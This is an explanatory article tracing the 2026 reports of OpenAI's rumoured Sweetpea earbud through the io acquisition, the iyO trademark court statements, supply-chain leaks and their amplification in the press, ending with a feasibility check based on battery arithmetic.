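# The 2026 reports that OpenAI's first device would be an AI earbud called Sweetpea

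## What was known about OpenAI's device before January 2026

Sweetpea is the reported internal codename of an audio device worn at the ear from OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The name became public in January 2026, when a pseudonymous leaker and then a Taiwanese newspaper described the device as OpenAI's first consumer hardware. OpenAI has never confirmed those reports. By the time they appeared, the company had been talking publicly about hardware for eight months, and a trademark lawsuit had led its staff to describe the product more precisely in court than its chief executive, Sam Altman, would on stage.

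### The purchase of io

On 21 May 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying io, a startup that Jony Ive had co-founded a year earlier. Ive had been Apple's chief designer and played a large part in the iPhone before leaving in 2019. io had a team of 55 people and no product on sale. OpenAI already owned 23 percent of it through a partnership signed in late 2024, and would pay $5 billion in stock for the rest, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's big hardware bet* (2025). That valued the whole company at about $6.5 billion, the price usually given for the deal, and made it OpenAI's most expensive acquisition up to then.

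*A letter from Sam & Jony* (Altman and Ive, 2025) named Ive's co-founders as Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan. Hankey had been vice president of industrial design at Apple. Tan spent 25 years there and, according to Fortune (2026), ran product design for the original iPhone and later led design work on the Apple Watch. Hankey and Tan both soon gave statements to a judge.

The sale did not include LoveFrom, the design firm that Ive started after leaving Apple. LoveFrom stayed independent and took on design work across OpenAI. The engineers at io, who are building the device, became OpenAI employees when the merger closed in July 2025, but Ive did not.

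OpenAI promised less about timing than much of the later coverage suggested. Text in the promotional video read "We look forward to sharing our work with you next year", as Axios recalled in *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026*. This was a promise to unveil something, and Axios pointed out in the week of the deal that nobody had promised to ship anything by then. Yet in December 2025 even a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc.* (2025) that the video "confirms that IO plans to release a product sometime in 2026".

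In the same video, Altman spoke of "a family of devices" (Michigan Public, *OpenAI forges deal with iPhone designer Jony Ive to make AI-enabled devices*, 2025). He also said that Ive had recently let him take home a prototype, which he called "the coolest piece [of technology] that the world will have ever seen" but did not describe (Kopytoff, Kahn and Oreskovic, *OpenAI's hiring of legendary former Apple design boss Jony Ive*, 2025). The prototype became important a month later because it is the only thing that a member of the io team described under penalty of perjury.

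Altman and Ive told OpenAI's employees more at a meeting on the day of the announcement. The Wall Street Journal reported their leaked remarks, which Quartz summarized. They described the device as a "companion" that would be aware of its surroundings and could sit on a desk or fit in a pocket. It would be neither a phone nor a pair of smart glasses, and Ive had been skeptical of building anything to wear. The 2026 shipping date began as an internal goal shared at this meeting. OpenAI aimed to ship the first version by the end of that year and to reach 100 million units faster than any company had before. AppleInsider reported that Altman said they would not reach that number "literally on day one".

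Axios also noted that week, citing the Journal, that the company might be pursuing "headphones and other devices with cameras". Business reporters had therefore raised the idea of a device for the ears before the January 2026 leak, though only vaguely.

OpenAI was entering a category with a poor record. The startup Humane, in which Altman was an early investor, released its AI Pin in 2024 as a hands-free alternative to the smartphone. Critics found it slow and prone to overheating, and the next year HP bought the company for $116 million and shut the product down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*, 2026). Reuters attributed such startups' stumbles to the heavy computing that generative AI demands (*OpenAI buys iPhone designer Ive's hardware startup, names him creative head*, 2025).

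### The iyO lawsuit and the statements in court

The name io led to a dispute within three weeks. iyO, an unrelated startup whose name sounds the same, was developing a $999 custom-fitted earpiece that it calls an audio computer. It had pitched its technology to Altman's personal investment firm and Ive's design firm in 2022. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI vs. iyO*, iyO's chief executive, Jason Rugolo, emailed Altman in March 2025 to ask for $10 million. Altman declined the same day, saying he was working on "something competitive", and told Rugolo it was called io. Rugolo later demonstrated the earpiece to io staff and offered to sell Tan the whole company for $200 million.

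iyO sued for trademark infringement on 9 June 2025. It claimed that OpenAI had known of its name for years, had refused to stop using a homophone, and had scared off its investors. On 20 June Judge Trina Thompson of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a temporary restraining order. The Associated Press (2025) printed the wording: until a further hearing, Altman, Ive and OpenAI could not use iyO's mark or anything confusingly similar, "including the IO mark", in marketing or selling "related products". OpenAI took down its announcement page and posted a note that it disagreed with the complaint. Altman called the suit "silly". A trademark lawyer, Josh Gerben, thought otherwise, and told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman fires back at 'silly' lawsuit*, that iyO's case looked strong and that OpenAI might find it easier to pick another name.

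The order restricted the use of a name and did not stop anyone from designing or building a device, although Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI court filings just revealed new details on AI device*, wrote that the suit was halting production. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order on 3 December 2025 and stressed that it was narrow. "Related products" meant products sufficiently similar to iyO's audio computer, so OpenAI could still use the name on unrelated ones.

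That gave OpenAI's side a reason to explain how its product differed from an earpiece. Its June filings contain three statements about this, each covering a different aspect.

Tan gave the most specific account, in a sworn declaration about the prototype that Altman had mentioned in the video. He said that the prototype was at least a year from sale and its design was not final, but that "it is not an in-ear device, nor a wearable device". This rules out an earbud, a pendant or a pin, but only for that prototype.

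io's lawyers made a claim about the product line. They told the court that io was at least a year from offering anything, and that "the first product it intends to offer is not an in-ear device". The claim reaches whatever io meant to sell first, even if the prototype changed. On the other hand it comes from a legal argument, with no oath behind it, and it leaves out the word "wearable".

Hankey, also in a declaration, said that io had "no current plans to offer a custom-molded earpiece product", which does not rule out an ordinary earbud with rubber tips.

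Much of the coverage conflated these statements. The American Bazaar reported that Tan had declared that io's first piece of hardware would not be an in-ear device, but that was the lawyers' claim. Tom's Guide reported that io staff had testified that "the device" would be neither in-ear nor wearable. The distinctions matter when checking later leaks against the court statements. An in-ear earbud as OpenAI's first product would contradict what the lawyers wrote. A device that rests behind the ear, as some of the January 2026 reports described, might not count as "in-ear", but it would still be a wearable and so could not be the prototype in Tan's declaration. An earbud as OpenAI's second or third product would not contradict anything the court was told in June 2025.

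These statements call for some caution, since OpenAI's side gained by sounding as unlike iyO as it could. But a false declaration carries a risk of perjury, and a product that later turned out to be an earbud would have exposed the falsehood to the same judge. The statements were probably true, and the lawyers probably drafted them no more broadly than they had to. OpenAI again maintained in a brief that its first hardware product "will not be an in-ear device". Judge Thompson quoted that brief in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which replaced the restraining order with a longer-lasting injunction.

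9to5Mac drew the opposite conclusion from the June filings, running a heading that io "obviously" planned an in-ear device. Marwan Rammah, an io engineer, stated that he had ordered a set of iyO headphones in March 2025, one of at least 30 sets that io bought around then to learn the state of audio products. io had also bought earbuds and hearing aids, and in a March email to Tan, Rammah suggested buying 3D scans of human ears as a starting point for ergonomics. Ear scans are of little use in designing a desktop object, so io was evidently giving serious thought to a device worn at the ear. But its lawyers described the purchases as part of a survey that included desktop and mobile, wired and wireless, and wearable and portable objects, so the purchases don't show which kind of device io chose.

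Altman's word "competitive" does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's device was an earbud. The Ninth Circuit cited correspondence in which io's side used the word, but it treated the two companies' goods as related mainly because both companies describe their products as replacing the traditional computer and offering a more natural way to use AI. A speaker could compete with iyO's earpiece in that sense.

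### What Altman and Ive said in the autumn

Ive and Altman revealed little more in public that year. Fortune (2025) reported that at OpenAI's developer conference in October, Ive told Altman on stage that the team had "15 to 20 really compelling product ideas" and that the challenge was to focus. The two confirmed that they were working on more than one device. "Hardware is hard," Altman said, and warned that it would take a while, according to iPhone in Canada's *Jony Ive Says His OpenAI Devices Will 'Make Us Happy'—Not Addicted* (2025). With that many ideas under consideration, an accurate report about one OpenAI prototype might not have described the first product.

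The fullest account came in November, in a joint interview at an event of Emerson Collective, the organization run by Steve Jobs's widow, Laurene Powell Jobs. Altman compared using current devices to walking through Times Square, with its flashing lights and small indignities, and using the new one to sitting in a cabin by a lake. It would learn the context of its owner's life and judge when to interrupt, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's first device is iPhone-level revolutionary*. People who had seen it were surprised by how simple it was. These descriptions could fit a pendant, an earbud or a box on a table. Their tone came partly from Ive, who had insisted early on that the product should make people smile. Altman recalled answering that people just want to be efficient, but Axios reported in *Jony Ive, Sam Altman* (2025) that he was now glad Ive had pushed.

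Altman also said, in a remark carried by OODAloop, that the team had dropped an earlier prototype. It had excited them, but he had felt no urge to "take a bite out of it". A design that did give him that feeling came later, and suddenly. He did not say whether this was the prototype he had taken home in the spring. If it was, Tan's declaration describes a design that OpenAI had abandoned by November, and is weaker evidence about the replacement. The lawyers' claim about the first product would be unaffected, because it did not depend on a particular prototype.

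Reports of the interview gave a release timeline of less than two years. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributed it to Altman and wrote that the device "will be released" in that time, while OODAloop attributed it to Ive and wrote only that the device might arrive by then. That timeline meant November 2027 at the latest, almost a year after the goal in the leaked staff meeting. It still allowed for a launch in autumn 2026, but nobody at OpenAI had committed to one.

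### How supply-chain leaks arise

OpenAI had said little about the device, so most of the details in circulation came from people who follow factories. Companies that design gadgets seldom build them. They hire a contract manufacturer, such as Foxconn or Luxshare, to assemble them, and the chips, batteries, microphones and casings come from dozens of other suppliers. Many people outside the designing company therefore have part of the plan long before a launch, such as a drawing of one component, a request for a price, or an estimate of how many units a factory should be ready to make.

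Some of them talk to analysts who track the suppliers for investors, to leakers who post under pseudonyms on X and its Chinese counterpart Weibo, and to business newspapers in Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia. Many of those newspapers' readers hold shares in the suppliers and want to know who has won an order. English-language technology sites translate or summarize the claims, and other sites then summarize those articles.

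A person at a supplier can know what that supplier has handled, such as the size of a casing, the chip a client asked about, or the country where assembly would take place. The same person usually cannot know whether the client will go ahead, which of several prototypes it will sell first, what the software will do, or when the product will launch. Volumes are especially unreliable, because the number a factory hears is often a forecast that the client gives so the factory can reserve capacity, and the client can later cut it. A supplier hoping for business, or an investor holding its shares, could also gain from a report that the order is large.

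In May 2025 Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst known for research on Apple's suppliers, posted what he called the findings of his industry research on OpenAI's device. He wrote that mass production would start in 2027, with assembly outside China and probably in Vietnam. The prototype, he said, was slightly larger than Humane's pin and as compact as an iPod Shuffle, Apple's old clip-on music player. It had cameras and microphones but no display, would rely on a phone or PC for computing, and could be worn around the neck. Kuo warned that the design might change. iClarified reprinted his findings, The Decoder reported on the wearable, and VietNamNet ran a story on the prospect that Vietnam would assemble it. The Decoder and VietNamNet both named Kuo and repeated his warning. He was the source for the claim in all three outlets.

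A month later Tan swore that the prototype in Altman's video was not a wearable. Kuo may have been wrong, or he may have been right about a different prototype, since io's lawyers told the court that the company had tried wearable designs among others. No public evidence settles which. Suppliers do learn the kind of details he gave about the factory, the year and the country, but the sworn evidence conflicted with his claim about how people would use the device.

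Some outlets introduced errors when repeating earlier reports. AppleInsider credited the Journal's account of the staff meeting to the Washington Post, and Tom's Guide described iyO's trademark suit as a copyright case. These errors are harmless alone, but they show how little sites check what they repeat. By the third week of January 2026, Axios was telling American readers about "alleged leaks" about an earbud called Sweetpea in *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming. Here's what we know so far*. The article also noted that Altman had given no firm description of the device.

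## The January 2026 earbud reports and where their claims came from

The "alleged leaks" that Axios mentioned go back to one pseudonymous account. On Monday, 12 January 2026, Smart Pikachu, a leaker who posts on X and Weibo, published a description of an OpenAI audio device codenamed Sweetpea. A week later, an OpenAI executive spoke briefly about the company's hardware at Davos. Within about two days, the Economic Daily, a Taiwanese business newspaper, reported a release month and a sales figure for the earbuds. Technology sites combined the three accounts. By 23 January, a reader could easily have believed that OpenAI had announced a September release for the earbuds and a forecast of up to 50 million sales in a year, but the company had announced neither.

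### The leak of 12 January

One detailed write-up, Android Authority's *OpenAI could launch earbuds with an 'unseen before' design later this year* (2026), appeared at 5:08 p.m. Eastern time on the day of the post. Other sites quoted more of the wording. Smart Pikachu made these claims:

- OpenAI was developing "a special audio product to replace Airpod", with the internal codename Sweetpea.
- The release would come "near September", a phrase quoted in TechRadar's *Big OpenAI leak claims the ChatGPT maker is developing an earbud-style wearable*.
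- The "volume projection" for the first year was 40 to 50 million units.
- Foxconn had instructions to prepare for five OpenAI devices by the fourth quarter of 2028. A pen and a "home style device" were still under consideration.
- Sweetpea was at the front of the line because Jony Ive's team had made it a priority.

The leaker also said the device had two capsules that rest behind the ears, a phone-class chip, and parts that cost about as much as a phone's.

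The post also contained gossip about the factories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Sweetpea" AI wearable allegedly takes aim at Apple's Airpods*, Foxconn had lost all of its AirPods work to its Chinese rival Luxshare and saw the OpenAI order as a chance to recover. The source probably works at Foxconn or close to it, since they know what Foxconn has to prepare, which contracts it has lost and how much it wants the new one. Such a person could well have heard a volume forecast and an assembly plan, but would have known much less about priorities inside Ive's team or OpenAI's launch date.

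Smart Pikachu's January post called the audio product "now confirmed", but the only support for this was the leaker's own earlier post. On 30 December 2025, Smart Pikachu had written that OpenAI's project, codenamed Gumdrop, could be a pen, a "to-go" audio device or both, as Android Authority reported in *OpenAI's mysterious hardware project could be a... pen?* (2025). The January post returned to the "to-go" device and gave it its own name, Sweetpea. In December the leaker had counted three projects in "vendor evaluation", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Working on Three Hardware Devices*, but two weeks later the count was five devices. Both counts can be right, since the first covers projects already in front of suppliers and the second covers a plan that runs to 2028, which can still change considerably before anything goes on sale.

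OpenAI made one publicly verifiable hardware move that week. On 15 January, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026) that the company had asked firms that manufacture in the United States for proposals to supply parts such as silicon, motors and packaging material for uses including consumer devices, robots and data centers. OpenAI gave no budget or time frame. The request fits the leaker's claim that OpenAI wanted to avoid building in China, but it does little to support the rest of the Sweetpea story, in which the likely place of assembly was Vietnam.

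### Lehane at Davos

On 19 January, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios in an on-stage interview during the World Economic Forum that OpenAI was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of 2026. He listed "devices" among the big things coming from the company that year and expected to have news to share "much later in the year". He would not say whether the device was a pin, an earpiece or something else.

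Lehane was vaguer about sales. Axios reported that he did not commit to selling the device in 2026 and said only that OpenAI was "looking at something in the latter part" of the year. He called that the "most likely" timeline, but added that "we will see how things advance". The article doesn't make it entirely clear whether this caution applied to the unveiling, the start of sales or both. A day later, Android Authority took it to be about sales in *Here's when OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device could be unveiled* (2026), and wrote that OpenAI planned to unveil the device in 2026 and "might also" start selling it then.

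In a separate interview at the same venue, Cristiano Amon, chief executive of the chipmaker Qualcomm, said his company had been working with OpenAI. He left it to OpenAI to say whether the device would use a Qualcomm chip. A week earlier, Smart Pikachu had named a Samsung chip as the favorite.

Lehane's remarks were consistent with the leaked September date, but they were weak evidence for the leak. The second half of the year includes five other months, and OpenAI had been hinting since May 2025 that it would show something in 2026. "Much later in the year" is also a slightly awkward fit for a product that was supposed to be in shops by September. Nothing he said indicated the device's shape or how many OpenAI would make, so he could have given the same answers about a speaker or a pin.

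### What the Economic Daily reported

The newspaper's report on the earbuds came out shortly after the Davos interview. English-speaking readers mostly learned of it through short summaries. Saleem (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its First Consumer AI Device*, an article for the technology site Wccftech, reported a likely launch in September 2026, a target of 40 to 50 million units in the first year, and probable manufacture by Foxconn in Vietnam. TechSpot (2026) listed the same three points. On 22 January, Shibu (2026), in *OpenAI Just Gave a Big Clue to What Its Secret Consumer Hardware*, written for the magazine Entrepreneur, gave the launch month and the unit target. None of the three articles cites any source for the newspaper's numbers, even an anonymous supplier.

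On 21 January, AI Gossip (2026), a feed on an investors' platform, posted the market commentator Dan Nystedt's summary of a "media report" about Sweetpea. Nystedt did not name the outlet, but the report gave the same month, range and assembler as the Economic Daily and cited Lehane. It was therefore probably the Economic Daily's report and must have appeared between 19 and 21 January.

This was the newspaper's second story about OpenAI hardware that month. The first was about the choice of factory, and summaries of it did mention sources. By 2 January the paper had reported, citing people in the supply chain, that OpenAI had moved its first device from Luxshare to Foxconn. Benzinga's *OpenAI Shifts AI Hardware Manufacturing To Foxconn* (2026) credited the story to UDN, the media group that publishes the Economic Daily, and added that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.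 The order moved because OpenAI did not want the product made in China. Foxconn would build it in Vietnam or the United States, for release in 2026 or 2027. According to TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly Shifts First AI Hardware Order from China's Luxshare to Foxconn*, the newspaper expected Foxconn to get the order exclusively. iClarified's *OpenAI Taps Foxconn to Build Jony Ive's AI Device, Drops Chinese Supplier* (2026) kept the phrase "red supply chain", a Taiwanese expression for suppliers from mainland China.

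At that point, according to The Decoder's *Project Gumdrop*, the newspaper reported that the device was still in the design phase and might be a smart pen or a portable audio gadget. Three weeks later, the same newspaper described the device as earbuds and gave a month and a unit volume. Smart Pikachu's post appeared between the two stories.

### The move from Luxshare to Foxconn

The change of manufacturer has better support than the rest of the January claims. The Information, a subscription technology news site, had already reported in September 2025 that Luxshare was working on a prototype for OpenAI. Luxshare's shares rose 10 percent the following Monday, as Abdullahi (2025) noted in *OpenAI's First Consumer Device Will Be Built by Apple Supplier Luxshare*, which shows how much such a report can be worth to a shareholder.

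DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese electronics trade newspaper, then reported the move to Foxconn, citing what it described as supply chain sources. *OpenAI's Gumdrop device aims to break free from Apple, Google grip*, by Jing and Hsiao, said that production of Gumdrop had already moved to Foxconn. In other coverage, DIGITIMES called Foxconn only "the leading candidate" for OpenAI's hardware. It pointed to the good relations between Sam Altman and Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, who had met several times in Taiwan. These are reasons to expect a deal, and some of the reporting may have been based on such expectations as much as on knowledge of a contract.

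Several articles argued that Foxconn was the natural choice because it already built OpenAI's servers. But the agreement announced on 20 November 2025 said only that the two companies would design data-center hardware together and prepare to manufacture it in the United States (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI got early access to the systems and an option to buy them, but did not commit to buying any. The agreement was not about consumer devices.

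In April 2026, Liang reported in the DIGITIMES article *OpenAI stirs smartphone industry with 2028 AI agent phone plans* that Luxshare alone would handle system integration and manufacturing for a planned OpenAI phone. OpenAI could have chosen different companies for the phone and the earbud. But if Liang's report is right, the objection to Luxshare that winter was narrower than "drops Chinese supplier" suggests.

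### One source or two

The September date and the sales figure appeared in both the leak and the Taiwanese newspaper, and many readers will have taken that as two sources agreeing. Each claim can be followed back to where it started:

| Claim | Earliest known appearance |
|---|---|
| Headphones as a possible OpenAI product | The Wall Street Journal, May 2025 |
| Assembly outside China, probably in Vietnam | Ming-Chi Kuo, May 2025 |
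| Luxshare as manufacturer | The Information, September 2025 |
| Foxconn in place of Luxshare | Smart Pikachu, 30 December 2025 |
| The name Sweetpea | Smart Pikachu, 12 January 2026 |
| Release around September 2026 | Smart Pikachu, 12 January 2026 |
| 40 to 50 million units in the first year | Smart Pikachu, 12 January 2026 |

Everything the English summaries credit to the Economic Daily's earbud report had therefore been public for at least a week. Even Vietnam had already appeared in coverage of the leak, for instance in Wareable's *Supply chain rumors suggest OpenAI is moving production to Vietnam* (2026).

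The newspaper could arguably count as a second source. Its reporters work close to Foxconn's headquarters in Taiwan, and its earlier story cited people in the supply chain. If Foxconn had received one forecast from OpenAI, two informants who had seen it would give the same range, so good reporting would be expected to produce matching numbers.

Still, the range, the month, the manufacturer and the country all match the leaker's, and the summaries contain nothing further. Independent reporting would normally turn up something new, such as a price, a component or a slightly different month. This was also the second time in three weeks that the newspaper had published the leaker's main points after the leaker did. On 30 December, Smart Pikachu wrote that a "dispute" over location had pushed the project from Luxshare toward Foxconn, with Vietnam as the target and an American plant as a possibility.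 The newspaper had that story by 2 January. It gave the same reason as the leaker, whom IBTimes UK quoted as writing "OpenAI does not want device made in China".

The newspaper may have copied the post, checked it with a contact who had also read it, or spoken to the same informant. It may also have had a separate informant who had seen the same forecast. The number has a single origin in all of these cases, and the newspaper's report would be strong evidence that the forecast existed only if it had a separate informant. The September date and the 40 to 50 million figure should count as one claim from one anonymous source, repeated by a newspaper.

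Smart Pikachu's shipment range was new and applied to a different product from the one in earlier rumors. In September 2025 TechNode (2025), summarizing the Chinese site Icsmart, reported a shipment target of 100 million for OpenAI's device, the same number Altman had mentioned to his staff in May. That report described the first product as a screenless smart speaker due in late 2026, with Luxshare assembling at least one device and another Chinese company, Goertek, supplying speaker modules.

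Other reporting supported the claim that OpenAI was working on an audio-based device. Heise's *OpenAI* (2026) cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had enlarged the team responsible for its audio features and models. TrendForce, citing the same outlet, reported that OpenAI was improving those models ahead of an eventual personal device. But a speaker needs good voice software just as much as an earbud does, so these reports are not evidence for one over the other.

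### How repetition made the claims firmer

Smart Pikachu wrote of a "volume projection", but the passages quoted in the press did not say whose it was. It could have been OpenAI's sales forecast or the capacity that Foxconn had to hold ready. Press reports removed this ambiguity within a day or so. On 13 January, SoundGuys' *The race for AI earbuds just got real* (2026) changed the phrase to "production volumes". Cult of Mac's *OpenAI's first device might take on AirPods* described OpenAI as "estimating shipments". Neowin's *New leak spills some beans around OpenAI's first AI device* (2026), which cited Cult of Mac for some details, referred to "projected shipments".

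After the Economic Daily's report, other outlets presented the number as a sales target. Saleem's text credited the newspaper with it, but the headline began with "OpenAI Says" and ended with "Expects To Sell Up To 50 Million Units In The First Year". Anyone who read only the headline would have thought that OpenAI had published a forecast. TechSpot wrote of "OpenAI projecting" those sales. Later, Windows Central's *OpenAI is rumored to debut a type of AI-powered earbuds* (2026) said that the company "plans to ship" that many. A factory's capacity, shipments to retailers and sales to customers are different quantities, but the reports moved from one to the next without new information about any of them.

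Nystedt's English summary is the strangest version. According to it, OpenAI would unveil the earbuds in September, shipments would reach 40 to 50 million "in 2027", and the report's source was Lehane. Lehane had given no figure and had refused to say whether the device was an earpiece, but within two days of his interview the anonymous claim was attributed to him. That mistake probably arose because the newspaper put his remarks and the leaked numbers in the same story, though it could have been made either in Taipei or in the English summary. Someone may have added the year because the first twelve months after a September launch fall mostly in 2027.

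News outlets also changed what Lehane had said, starting with Axios, which had interviewed him. Axios first reported that OpenAI was on track to "unveil" a device, with no commitment on sales. In a follow-up the same week, it wrote that the device was "scheduled to be released" in the second half of 2026, though it kept the "most likely" caveat. HotHardware wrote in *OpenAI's Mysterious Hardware Device Finally Has A Launch Timeframe* (2026) that the company was poised to "bring its hardware to market". TechSpot wrote that OpenAI "has confirmed" a launch that year. Shibu's article describes OpenAI as on track to "announce" a device, but the summary at the top refers to a release later in the year.

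GMX's *OpenAI is 'on track to launch its debut physical device in 2026'* went further by putting the whole phrase in quotation marks. Lehane's quoted words were only "on track", and the article itself uses "unveil", not "launch". An established phone maker would launch a phone within weeks of unveiling it. But OpenAI had never sold a consumer device, and its staff had told a court that they were still working on the design, so customers could wait many months after the unveiling to receive one.

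Some outlets distorted the claims in other ways. Smart Pikachu said Foxconn was preparing for five devices by the end of 2028. Tom's Guide's *AirPods killer?* turned these into five prototypes ahead of a launch planned for the fourth quarter of 2028. It told readers to expect a long wait, although it also gave September as the possible arrival of the earbuds. Windows Central reversed the newspaper's report that Luxshare was being dropped, saying that OpenAI could be looking to partner with Luxshare but might close the deal with Foxconn.

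Wareable inferred that a release in late 2026 was most likely, because moving from a smaller manufacturer to a giant like Foxconn usually means that a project has left the prototype stage. That doesn't fit the rest of the leak. The leaker said Luxshare had taken all of the AirPods work from Foxconn, so it could hardly have been too small for a mass-market earbud. The stated reason for the move was the factory's location, which has no bearing on how finished the product was.

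Reports also changed which product they called OpenAI's first device, something OpenAI itself had never specified. Early in January, Saleem's *OpenAI's First Consumer Device Is Shaped Like A Pen, Launching In 2026-2027* relied on the Economic Daily to report that the first product was a pen. Later that month, Saleem cited the same newspaper in a story about earbuds. On 22 January, TelecomLive's *OpenAI's mystery AI gadget tipped to be an audio headset, suggests report* (2026) presented the audio product as a replacement for the pen rumor and described OpenAI as moving closer to mass production.

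Some outlets separated what OpenAI had confirmed from what had leaked. Heise reported Lehane's statement as a confirmation and the ear device as an alleged leak, and said it remained unclear what OpenAI was working on. On 21 January Tom's Guide, in *ChatGPT earbuds may be coming in 2026*, attributed the sales goal to "one report" and noted that OpenAI had confirmed no name, specifications, price or launch date. MacRumors' *OpenAI on Track to Unveil First AI Device This Year* (2026), published the same day, was the most useful. It recalled the court filings which suggested that the device would not be a wearable, and it raised the possibility that the leak concerned a different product from the one OpenAI would launch first. That reading was sensible on that week's evidence, because it allowed both the leak about Sweetpea and the OpenAI lawyers' account of the first product to be true.

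### Smart Pikachu's record

The press gave readers little help in judging the leaker's reliability. Gizmodo (2026) introduced Smart Pikachu as someone who had previously shared information on unreleased Apple products, but didn't say whether that information was accurate. MacRumors, a site that follows Apple rumors closely, credited the account with accurate supply-chain details about Chinese Android hardware in a December 2025 article listed on its *Smart Pikachu* page.

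That counts in the leaker's favor because it suggests contacts among component makers, but it is weaker evidence about an American company's first consumer product, and weaker still about launch dates. The leaker's Apple claims from that winter add little. They described a new under-screen Face ID system and a variable-aperture camera for the iPhone 18 Pro, and a new display cutout for the iPhone 17e. Nobody could yet check them because Apple had released neither phone when the Sweetpea post appeared. The leaker's earlier post about OpenAI was only two weeks old, and OpenAI had not confirmed that one either.

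The release date was the easiest of the 12 January claims to test, and it turned out to be wrong. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "AI companion" was expected "sometime next year". The leaker may still have been describing a real device, since hardware projects often slip and companies reorder their plans. But the date was the one detail on which the leaker, the newspaper and, apparently, Lehane had all seemed to agree, and that agreement did not make it more reliable.

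## Whether the leaked earbud design could work

Nobody outside OpenAI and its suppliers has published a test of Sweetpea, but the leak described the hardware in some detail, so the design can be checked against published measurements of earbuds, phones and small AI models. Running a chatbot all day on an earbud's own chip is far out of reach, but an earbud that cleans up the wearer's voice, recognizes a few commands and relies on a data center for the conversation is close to what other companies already build.

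### The leaked parts

Smart Pikachu described a metal device shaped like an "eggstone", with two pill-shaped units inside that rest behind the ears. SoundGuys and Gizmodo took the egg to be a case. Wareable pictured something closer to a hearing aid, with most of the hardware behind the outer ear and a smaller detachable piece, probably a speaker or sensors. Android Authority called the egg "the main device", so it could instead be a small pocket computer, with the two units as its microphones and speakers.

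The leaker said that the "main processor target" was a 2-nanometer "smart phone style chip", with Samsung's Exynos line "most favored". The word "target" suggests OpenAI had not made a final choice. "2-nanometer" refers to a manufacturing generation, and each new generation generally does the same work with less power. Samsung advertises its 2-nanometer phone chip, the Exynos 2600, with ten processor cores, graphics for demanding games and support for 320-megapixel cameras. An earbud needs almost none of that, so a stripped-down version would make more sense than the phone chip itself. But a full phone chip would help explain the leaker's claim that the parts would cost about as much as a phone's.

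A second, custom chip would let the device "replace iPhone actions by commanding Siri", Apple's voice assistant. The wearer could presumably ask the earbud to send a message or start a timer, and the chip would have Siri do it.

According to The Decoder, the leaked drawing had labels for an EMG signal window, a ceramic window for skin contact, a main board with a lithium-ion battery, and a module that sends and receives ultrasound. EMG, or electromyography, measures the small voltages that muscles produce when they contract. Electrodes behind the ear might detect a clenched jaw, which could let the wearer dismiss a reminder without speaking. The ceramic window could cover a sensor that checks whether the device is being worn, as a sensor in Apple's AirPods Pro 3 already does. An ultrasonic module emits sound too high for people to hear and picks up the echoes, which could reveal a nearby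 hand or object. Wareable guessed that the module was for sensing the wearer's surroundings.

These uses are guesses based on the names of the parts. Engineers often put sensors in a prototype to test whether to keep them, so the drawing is weak evidence about what a finished Sweetpea would do.

### How a spoken request travels

With most earbuds, a question to an AI assistant takes this route:

1. The earbud's microphones pick up the voice along with background noise. A small program on the earbud reduces the noise and waits for a button press or a wake phrase such as "Hey Siri".
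2. The earbud compresses the sound and sends it to the phone over Bluetooth.
3. An app on the phone passes it on to a data center over Wi-Fi or the mobile network.
4. In the data center, one model turns the speech into text, a language model writes an answer, and a third model reads it aloud. Some newer systems use a single model that takes in and produces sound directly.
5. The spoken answer comes back through the phone to the earbud.

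On-device processing moves some or all of the fourth step to the phone or the earbud. The assistant can then work without a signal, and the recording can stay on its owner's devices, but the answer won't necessarily come sooner. Guégain and Coignion (2026), in *The Battery Price of edge AI*, ran small language models on two phones and a server and timed the wait for the first token (a word or piece of a word). The wait was 0.24 to 1.13 seconds on an iPhone 14, 0.48 to 1.41 seconds on a Pixel 8, and 0.12 to 0.62 seconds on a server handling many requests at once. In real use, a request to the server would also have to cross the network, and a poor connection could erase the server's lead.

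Press reports disagreed on how much of this work Sweetpea would do itself. Axios wrote that it would rely on AI in the cloud, meaning in data centers. In *OpenAI's "Sweetpea" Earbuds To Use Samsung's 2nm Exynos Chip*, Saleem relayed a Taiwanese report that the earbuds would rely heavily on the cloud and use the Exynos for some processing on the device. TechSpot also expected most of the work to happen in the cloud. But Windows Central wrote that the device would handle AI tasks locally "rather than sending requests to the cloud". Gizmodo thought the chip could let the device work without a phone.

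In the passages the press quoted, Smart Pikachu named a type of chip but did not say where the AI would run. The claims about local processing were probably inferences from the chip. The earbud may also have been confused with Gumdrop, the pen-like device, which would run OpenAI's models locally according to Saleem's article.

### What a battery that small can power

Some illustrative arithmetic shows why the cloud version is more believable. Suppose an earbud has a battery of 50 milliamp-hours at 3.7 volts. Its energy is

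50 mAh × 3.7 V = 185 milliwatt-hours, or about 0.19 watt-hours.

A phone-class chip drawing 3 watts would empty the 0.185 watt-hour battery in a little under four minutes. Streaming audio at 30 milliwatts would empty it in about 6.2 hours.

The battery and the streaming figure are both realistic. A teardown covered in MacRumors' *AirPods Pro 3 Impossible to Repair, Earn Score of 0* (2025) found a 0.221 watt-hour cell in the earbud. Apple's *AirPods Pro 3 Technical Specifications* list up to eight hours of listening with noise cancellation, which implies an average power draw of about 28 milliwatts.

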